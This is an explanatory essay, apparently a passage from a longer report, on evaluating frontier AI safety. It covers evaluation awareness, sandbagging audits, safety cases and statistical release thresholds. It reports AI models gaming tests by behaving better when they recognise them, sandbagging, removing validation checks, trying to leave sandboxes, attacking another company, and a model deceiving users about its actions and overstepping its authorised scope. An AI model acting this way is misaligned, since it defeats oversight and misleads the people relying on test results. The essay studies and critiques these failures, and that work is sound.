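OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, this standard could produce up to two false alarms even if nothing had changed. Across disallowed content and misaligned behavior, OpenAI reported four significant changes, so one or two of them may be due to chance.

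The GPT-5.6 card should also have scored the forecasts OpenAI published for the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI had since changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison between those forecasts and the actual rates infeasible. It said it would prioritize making such comparisons possible in future cards. Instead, it reported how well the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. This tests the simulation but not the forecast, because it uses conversations from after GPT-5.5's release.

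This problem will recur as developers improve their methods, unless they plan for it. They could keep the old graders and filters and run them once more on a sample of real conversations, even after better versions exist. OpenAI could then publish a score for each old forecast alongside its new forecasts, and readers would know how large a margin of error to allow.

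## Models that recognize a test

Replaying real conversations also has the advantage that the inputs do not look like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not it writes this down. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is in use, and one that hides an ability will look less capable than it is.

### Why a larger test does not help

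Suppose that a model fails on 2% of requests when it takes them for real use and on 0.5% when it takes them for a test. It recognizes 80% of test requests as tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. Its failure rate in the test is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%

and its failure rate after release is

0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%

The 95% interval around the test result is about 0.2% to 1.4% with 1,000 prompts and 0.74% to 0.86% with 100,000. The additional prompts make the evaluator more certain of the test result, even though it is less than half the true value.

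If the requests are otherwise alike, the error is

bias = (share of test requests taken for tests − share of real requests taken for tests) × (failure rate when the model recognizes a test − failure rate when it does not)

In the example, the bias is (0.80 − 0.05) × (0.5% − 2%), or about −1.1 percentage points. It disappears if either difference is zero, so a model that recognizes every test but behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes one gives accurate results.

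### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Studies of evaluation awareness measure three things: whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it mentions the test in its written reasoning, and whether its behavior changes as a result. Only a change in behavior makes the test result wrong.

Williams and colleagues measured the first two for GPT-5.2, along with metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how the model is overseen or graded.

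| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | Almost 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Recognition stated in reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The first row probably overstates how often GPT-5.2 recognizes a test while working on a task. The detector was a separate copy of the model that received the whole record of a conversation and was asked directly where it came from, whereas a model working on a task gets no such question. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a typical test name. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the detector labeled 99.9% of the records as tests, but the working model never mentioned that its alignment was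 being tested. Some of the 5.4% of real conversations labeled as tests did resemble tests, because the users were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The 26.8% in the second row pools 15 tests for scheming, but it comes mostly from one of them. That test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, accounted for roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. The model stated that it recognized the test in 43.7% of those samples, and in none of the samples from eight of the other tests.

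Stated recognition is also only a lower bound on recognition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives two reasons: models probably sometimes recognize a test without writing it down, and outside researchers can see only part of most models' reasoning. (The title's "specification gaming" means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.)

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared how often six open models said they recognized a test with signs of recognition in their internal activity. They looked for those signs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the best probe for each model identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test contained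 no sign of recognition, and the probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly with whether the reply mentioned a test (below 0.19 for every model). Part of the probe's success may come from differences in subject and style between the benchmarks and the real chats, since the researchers did not match the two sets of prompts.

Models have become more likely to say that they recognize a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports rates of 1–3% in behavioral audits of earlier Anthropic models and 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic describes the rate as significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in prior models. Training may be part of the cause. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared successive training stages of OLMo 3, an open model. The rate rose substantially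 only in the last stage, which was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They suggest that during this stage models may learn to anticipate what an evaluator will reward.

### Experiments that raise recognition

The simplest way to find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is to tell the model that it is in one. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note saying so at the start of each prompt. The note made almost all the models say more often that they recognized the test, and it greatly reduced their measured bias.

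*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. Adding a sentence to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered this rate to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.1 cheated more, but its test results would be a better guide to its behavior outside tests. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

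Telling a model that somebody may be watching has a similar effect. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues tested ten models. The models followed rules more often when told that their answers might be monitored, by an average of 5 to 50 percentage points. The increase also depended on which value a rule required a given model to set aside, so an evaluator cannot measure the effect once and apply the same correction to every test.

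Such notes give only a rough measure of the bias. If a model already suspects a test in half of the runs without a note, the comparison captures only about half of the difference in behavior between no suspicion and certainty. A note can also act as an instruction to behave well, which would make the effect of recognition look larger than it is.

### Experiments that suppress recognition

Researchers can also weaken a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a method called steering, they find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies this recognition and subtract it while the model runs. If the model then misbehaves more, researchers usually conclude that its awareness of the test had been suppressing the misbehavior.

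Feng and colleagues tested that conclusion on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They identified neurons that were unusually active or inactive when the model wrote about being tested, and fixed them at their ordinary values. The model then almost never wrote that it was being tested, and it refused fewer harmful requests.

On questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, the intervention still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%. The same intervention on randomly chosen neurons lowered refusals only to 54.5%. The missing statements about a test therefore did not explain most of the drop in refusals.

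The team then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals while stated recognition stayed suppressed. From the comparison, they attributed 48–57% of the fall in refusals to a direct effect on refusal, at most 4–10% to the loss of stated recognition, and the remaining 39–47% to unstated recognition and other internal changes.

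A simple steering experiment would have attributed the whole effect to awareness, overstating awareness's contribution at least twofold. This breakdown comes from one modestly sized model, and the split may differ in others. But anyone who reports a steering result should first check whether the intervention weakens refusals directly.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Awareness of a test does not always make a model look safer. In one test, OpenAI's models respected warnings less often than in real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points for the six models in the study. The models said they were in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

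The model's success depended on what it guessed the test was for. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of runs where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. A model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen, who ran the study, caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

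*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split in Qwen3-32B, an open model. When the model's reasoning described a harmful request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when its reasoning described the request as a test of its limits. Suppressing both kinds of recognition together could therefore leave the average compliance rate almost unchanged, even if each kind had a large effect.

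These two findings are only correlations, because the wording of a task may influence both the model's guess and its behavior. *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace* reports one such correlation, a 22-point change in behavior first attributed to a model's stating that it was being tested. The effect vanished in a preregistered repeat with new samples.

### What system cards have concluded

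Anthropic has published steering results for several models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes the results in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. Suppressing internal features related to fake or suspicious content made the model much less likely to say it was being tested and increased its misaligned behavior.

The effect was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibiting awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic offered two readings. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than it appears in the tests. Alternatively, asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would do the same with real attackers.

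If the second reading is correct, the first bracket of the bias formula is close to zero for such requests. Anthropic could check this by looking for the same internal signals in real attempts at misuse. Feng and colleagues' result suggests a third reading, in which the steering weakened refusals directly and the tests were more accurate than either experiment implies.

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a measure more closely tied to behavior. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal signals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge gives the transcript a high score if awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts got a high score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

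cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The omission matters a great deal. If awareness prevented misbehavior in every one of those transcripts, the true rate of misbehavior in the audited situations would be 43 points higher than the measured one. If it only changed the tone of some replies, the measured rate would be right. The judge also infers the influence from a single run, whereas an experiment would compare runs with and without awareness.

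Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a capability evaluation might sandbag, or conceal what it can do. A developer might then release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Sandbagging differs from poor elicitation because the model itself could defeat an evaluator's attempts to bring out its best performance.

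The best evidence on detection comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blind test by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. Two teams of three or four people competed. The red team prepared five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Some underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the referee confirm that the ability was still there. The others performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to cause false alarms. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

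| Phase | What the blue team could use | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcripts, prompting and internal probes | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Further training of the models as well | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the team missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. This shows that 160 hours of expert work can end without a reliable answer. The methods may still be no worse than guessing, since flipping a coin for each model would do as badly about one time in five.

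The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, and neither transcripts nor prompting revealed the sandbagging. Probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one model across many tasks, but the odd habits in the honest models also triggered them.

Further training was the most useful method. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task returned every sandbagging model to full performance. Some honest models improved too, so a rise in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That uncertainty hardly matters for a claim that a model cannot do something, because the developer needs to know how well the model performs after training, whatever held it back before.

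Training the models on tasks where they were not sandbagging did not restore their performance on tasks where they were sandbagging. Evaluators therefore need a correct example of the task they care about, and they have none for novel weapons. Outside evaluators also often lack permission to train a model.

Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag for their own reasons. But the red team trained the behavior directly, so the blue team had no reasoning to read. A model that planned its underperformance in writing would be easier to catch, and Taylor and colleagues think current models would be unlikely to evade even basic monitoring.

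According to Infobae, OpenAI's audits found that some models in 2026 removed validation checks and tried to leave an isolated environment.

### Reducing the bias

More realistic inputs make test requests harder to distinguish from real ones. The GPT-5.2 results are encouraging because the detector labeled simulated and real conversations as tests about equally often. That comparison replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, which is easier than putting a new model into an old model's conversations. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was a harder check, and it also came close. The simulation predicted that the model would say it was being tested 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 2.2.

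According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal a test even when the conversation is real, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Adding detail to a scenario may not hide the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the setting was. Models may therefore recognize a test that asks for help with a nerve agent, however carefully evaluators write the background.

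Reading a model's reasoning takes little effort, and it can work well if the model writes down what it notices. Two studies checked this using models that other researchers had trained to add more type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, during tests. The extra labels reveal a change in behavior whether or not the reasoning mentions a test. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* found that such models normally put nearly all of their recognition of tests into words, but not when told to answer without reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams regenerated parts of the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The two models still used more labels in tests, with gaps of 7.0% and 65.3%. A developer who trains a model to stop mentioning tests may therefore remove the warning while the test results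 remain biased.

Evaluators can also drop the runs in which a model mentions a test and check whether the result changes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports this check for a comparison between cues in a user's message and cues in a tool's output. The filter removed 2.7% of the transcripts with cues in the user's message and 0.9% of those with cues in the tool's output, and the difference between the two conditions shrank by no more than 0.002 for any model. This is good evidence that stated recognition did not produce the finding, but unstated recognition still could have. When a filter removes many more runs, the remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, because models tend to mention a test when the prompt looks suspicious.

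Internal measurements can detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so, but they require access to the model's workings, and a probe may respond to format or topic instead. Anthropic is also trying to reduce the second bracket of the formula. As cheema notes, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave asks it to act consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Evaluators still need to verify that a model does this by varying whether it recognizes the test and comparing the results.

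The comparison is worth publishing even when it is imprecise. In the opening example, the model recognized 80% of test requests and failed on 0.8%. Suppose that steering lowers recognition to 10% and the failure rate rises to 1.85%. Extending the trend to the 5% recognition expected in real use gives an estimate of 1.9%. If half of the rise was a side effect of steering, as in QwQ-32B, the estimate falls to 1.4%. The developer could then report a measured rate of 0.8% and an adjusted rate of 1.4% to 1.9%. A reader deciding whether a 1% failure rate is tolerable would know that the measured rate alone is not enough.

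## Combining evidence and deciding how much is enough

To decide whether to release a system, a developer has to combine the adjusted failure rate with capability scores, red-team reports and forecasts from replayed conversations, each with its own errors and assumptions. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

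### How a safety case fits together

A safety case has a top claim about a system in a stated use. Sub-claims support the top claim, evidence supports each sub-claim, and an argument explains why the sub-claims, if true, would be enough to establish the top claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable before the argument can start.

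Tests cannot settle some sub-claims. For example, Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro included the sub-claim that severe damage requires both stealth and situational awareness, which is a claim about every possible route to damage.

In a newer example, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI says the assessments complement its own safety cases. The table below lists the four claims Apollo will assess, with examples of suitable evidence and of how it could mislead.

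| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | Training data, grading rules, records of changes during training | Nobody noticed a flaw in the grading |
| Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion | Null results from hostile tests | The model recognizes the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs and alerts from staff use | The monitoring misses attempts |
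| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Trials in which monitors look for planted misbehavior | Planted misbehavior is easier to spot than the real kind |

The claim about detectable reasoning matters more than its place at the bottom suggests, because two other claims depend on it. If monitors cannot detect a model's plans, clean logs and clean test results are both much weaker evidence.

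How doubts about sub-claims combine depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose a top claim needs four sub-claims to be true, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the developer can be 81% sure of all four. Whatever the relationship between the doubts, the figure stays between 80% and 95%.

An argument from layers of protection depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently, because harm occurs only when every layer fails. Three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions let through 0.1% if their misses are independent, and 10% if they all miss the same ones. Testing each layer separately gives the same results in both cases. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system from a component examined in isolation.

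OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a layered argument. During training, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), it relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Alignment and system-level controls become more important as more people get access. OpenAI says it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. In July, it had learned not to rely on sandboxing alone when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

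### What OpenAI wants before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, applies the idea well before release. It calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the complexity of each new level of capability makes it hard for them to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

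According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this stage of training. A model that passes the review therefore still needs a separate argument for its release. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognize tests and set levels of recognition that would block a run.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review procedure. Once the safety documentation is complete, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new finding,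 such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company immediately starts a plan to pause all affected runs.

The dissent may be more useful than the extra vetoes. Three leaders who read the same document are all missing whatever it left out, so their approvals are not independent checks. A dissenter who goes back to the evidence can find those omissions, but still has the same employer as the leaders and probably shares many of their assumptions.

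thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that they are not all at one level of management. thezvi worries about cases built by enumerating risks, which can answer every item on a list and miss a danger that isn't on it. The same commentary wants any attempt at misbehavior to count as an incident, even if something blocks it or the model strategically gives up. thezvi considers the full set of guidelines a great improvement on current practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

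Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Unlike the head of safety, who can veto a training run, the advisory group therefore has no veto.

According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate and relevant risks from misaligned models and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. That wording, like OpenAI's, doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to call a risk acceptable. Anthropic's 2026 policy relies on documents called Risk Reports.

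### When three passes count for little more than one

Evidence is hardest to combine when several tests agree. Suppose an unsafe model passes each of three tests with probability 0.1, a safe model always passes, and the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Three passes therefore reduce the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 0.1%.

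Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an unsafe model can defeat all three tests at once, perhaps because it recognizes tests and behaves well in them. Otherwise the tests work as before. The probability that an unsafe model passes all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

and the chance that a model with three passes is unsafe is

0.051 / (1 + 0.051) ≈ 4.8%

This is almost 50 times the earlier figure, even though the test results are identical. Checking the tests one at a time would not reveal the problem. If unsafe models without the trick passed each test only 5.3% of the time, 10% of all unsafe models would still pass each test, and the answer would still be 4.8%.

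Passing a thousand more tests with the same weakness would leave the chance that the model is unsafe at 4.8%. Passing one test without that weakness would cut it to 2.5%, even if unsafe models pass that test half the time. A developer who already has three clean results should therefore look for a different kind of evidence, even if it is weaker on its own.

Kaur gives a general reason for this limit. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on that strategy. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then implies that all the tests together can reveal no more than the strategy itself does. In the example, three tests would provide about 10 bits of evidence (ten halvings of the odds) if they were independent, but they provide 4.3 because they share a weakness. Further tests add almost nothing.

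Three tests may all be wrong because the model recognizes them as tests, or because they use the same grader, elicitation setup or incomplete list of threats. The grader, setup and list are easier to change than a model's strategy, so a developer can make the tests less dependent on each other by giving each one to a team that chooses its own methods.

Kaur suggests calculating an "evidential ceiling" for each source in a safety case, meaning the most that one result from it could change a belief. A case that claimed more confidence than its sources could jointly support would be unsound. Kaur has not worked out how to combine the ceilings. Adding them can overstate the evidence, as in the three-test example, where the sum would be 10 bits instead of 4.3. Kaur is also not confident that the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative argument.

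### How much evidence a release needs

Whether a 4.8% chance of an unsafe model is tolerable depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

P(unsafe) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay

Dividing both sides by P(safe) and by the cost of a wrong release gives

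odds that the model is unsafe ≤ 1/L

A test result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, so it justifies release only if that ratio is no higher than

τ = 1/(L × prior odds)

If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a delay (L = 100) and the developer starts from even odds, τ is 0.01, so the chance that the model is unsafe has to fall to about 1%. Three independent passes easily meet that standard, but they miss it once the 5% chance of a shared weakness is included. Release would then make sense only if L were below about 20. To release at L = 100, the developer would have to get the chance of a shared weakness below about 0.9%.

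That is difficult to show by experiment. To establish with 95% confidence that unsafe models pass all three tests less than 1% of the time, a developer would need to test about 300 independently made unsafe models and find that none passed all three. The blind sandbagging test by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners used five models in total, some of them honest.

For benchmarks, the rule gives the minimum number of prompts a model must complete without a failure. The table starts from even odds that the model is safe and keeps Kaur's assumption that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one. The figures for L = 100 are Kaur's.

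| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Prompts needed if L = 100 | Prompts needed if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | About 1,830 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | About 18,400 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | About 184,200 |

If a wrong release is judged a hundred times worse, the number of prompts needed only doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of τ. It also depends on the logarithm of the starting odds, so if nine in ten candidate models were unsafe instead of half, the top-left figure would rise from 915 to 1,351. If the harm is ten times rarer, ten times as many prompts are needed. People who disagree greatly about how bad a wrong release is may therefore agree on roughly how large a benchmark should be, provided they agree on how rare the harm is.

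Kaur calculates that three red-team campaigns that all fail to break the model also meet the standard of τ = 0.01, if each campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. This requires the campaigns to be independent of one another, which the three tests above were not.

The rule simplifies the decision by allowing only release or delay. A developer can also release a model to a small group, which reduces the harm from a mistake and so the amount of evidence needed. The rule doesn't specify whose losses to count. A developer that bears all the losses from a delay but only a tenth of the harm from a wrong release would act as if L were 10, not 100. It would release with up to a 9% chance that the model is unsafe, while the limit that serves the public interest is 1%.

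### Who carries the burden of proof

If L × prior odds is 1 or less, τ is at least 1, and the rule allows release with no test evidence. Much of the dispute over the burden of proof is about the values of L and the prior odds. One side wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, and the other wants restrictions only after someone has demonstrated a danger. If L is 100, waiting for a demonstration makes sense only for someone who already puts the odds that the model is unsafe at 1 to 100 or lower.

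The best reason to demand evidence of safety before deployment is that evidence of danger may come too late. Older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes, but some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. A system may also gain abilities before adequate safeguards exist, and it might conceal those abilities.

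Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, add a reason not to wait for visible damage in everyday use. They argue that many failures look plausible, spread across several components and weaken the people and institutions that would have caught them. Requiring visible damage before acting would therefore delay action most where oversight had declined most. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such failures are.

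The best reply is that nobody can meet the burden for the rarest harms. No affordable benchmark can rule out a failure that happens once in ten million requests, and tests alone do not set an upper bound on what a model can do. A strict rule would therefore block every powerful model, including those that would do a lot of good, or developers would quietly interpret it so loosely that it had no effect. Some evidence also comes only from use. For example, OpenAI learned by releasing the model that its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

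Caution also has measurable costs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security for research caused OpenAI significant costs and delays, and that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation being monitored. If competitors do not take similar precautions, the more careful company loses ground and its spending buys the public less protection.

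An exchange in thezvi's commentary on Astra 6.1 suggests where to set the limit on acceptable risk. Sean Heelan argues that OpenAI should train models only if it can guarantee that they will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that the difficulty of doing so is the company's problem. thezvi answers that the right amount of expected damage is not zero, and that some interference would be acceptable if OpenAI could easily afford the damage and paid for it. This reasoning does not extend to damage without a limit, such as wrecking the internet.

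That distinction seems sound. If a harm is limited and the victims can be compensated, a developer can reasonably release a model and correct problems as they appear. If a harm is irreversible, the developer should carry the burden of proof, even though no developer can fully meet it. In practice, this means restricting access while the evidence is weak, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities.

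OpenAI's public position has moved in this direction. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, propose that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that developers should not pursue AI that improves itself without human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely."

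A rule of this kind may matter less than the release schedule. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving. In The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames the culture rather than a missing rule, and says rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He wants the rigor of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a developer could formally accept the burden of proof and still spend only as much time meeting it as the launch date allows.

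### Numbers for harms that have never happened

The release rule requires probabilities, but unprecedented harms have no record from which to calculate them. Critics can fairly call a figure such as "one in 10,000" false precision, because it is a judgment that looks like a measurement. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "uncertainty laundering" when weakly supported AI output loses its original uncertainty as it becomes a polished document. A risk estimate can lose its uncertainty in the same way between an analyst's notes and a summary for the board.

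An exact number can also measure the wrong thing. InfoCom reports that OpenAI proposes to base its capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

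*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine it. Stating the tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm also makes any later weakening visible. All twelve companies in the review scored below 25% for defining their tolerances, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so everyone's standards could fall together.

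Rough numbers can also show which judgment a decision depends on. In the three-test example, experts might put the chance of a shared weakness anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. With L at 100, the decision changes at about 0.9%, so the estimate cannot settle whether to release the model. But the developer can still conclude from it that running another benchmark with the same weakness would be a waste of time. The objection is right about single figures, and giving a range along with the point in it at which the decision would change addresses the problem.

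### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI cancelled

In late September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI scrapped the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests raised safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive and not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also did worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization, pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

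The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models, so the cancellation was a response to the model's test results and not part of the pause.

Bad results of this sort are easier to act on than good ones. Models usually behave better when they recognize a test, so a model that still does worse than its predecessor is probably worse in use too, although OpenAI's models have sometimes behaved worse in tests than in real coding work. Comparing a model with its predecessor also avoids the need for an accurate absolute rate, as long as the tests distort both models' results about equally. Jain's quoted remarks include no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the regression was or how much worse than GPT-6 Astra a model must be for OpenAI to hold it back.

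The low cost of delay also favored caution, because it means a high L and therefore a low tolerance for bad results. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for further training, so it lost less than it would have by abandoning the work. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Because safety and commercial interest both favored the decision, the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

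Both sides of the dispute over the burden of proof could have supported this decision, because the tests had found a fault. OpenAI's decision in August to put its largest planned training run on hold is closer to a test of the stricter rule. Nobody had shown that the run would produce a dangerous model, but according to Help Net Security, the company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding." However, OpenAI acted only after its agents had attacked another company.

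## How results are reported and what standards require

OpenAI's public remarks about GPT-6.1 Astra gave no rates, but developers disclose far more about the models they release, mostly in system cards. To evaluate a result in a system card, a reader needs to know what the developer tested, how many trials it ran, how many failed, and who or what decided which trials were failures. Few published results include all of this information.

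### What system cards leave out

The level of detail can vary even within a single card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives intervals for its refusal rates but not the number of hours outside firms spent attacking the safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how many transcripts evaluation awareness seems to have influenced but gives little or no estimate of the effect on the results.

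Reports of no failures need the most care, because "0%" looks the same whether it comes from ten trials or ten thousand. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that several developers who reported zero or near-zero results counted different things. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted challenge tasks under a rule called pass@30, which counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. In its Gemini report, Google also required one success per challenge, but it allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge's complexity.

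Suppose three developers each report no successes in 1,200 attempts. The first made all its attempts at one task, the second made 30 at each of 40 tasks, and the third made one at each of 1,200 tasks. The first developer tested one task thoroughly but learned almost nothing about any other. The second has only 40 independent tasks, so it can say with 95% confidence only that the model would solve fewer than 7.2% of similar tasks within 30 attempts. The third can say with the same confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.25% of attempts at similar tasks.

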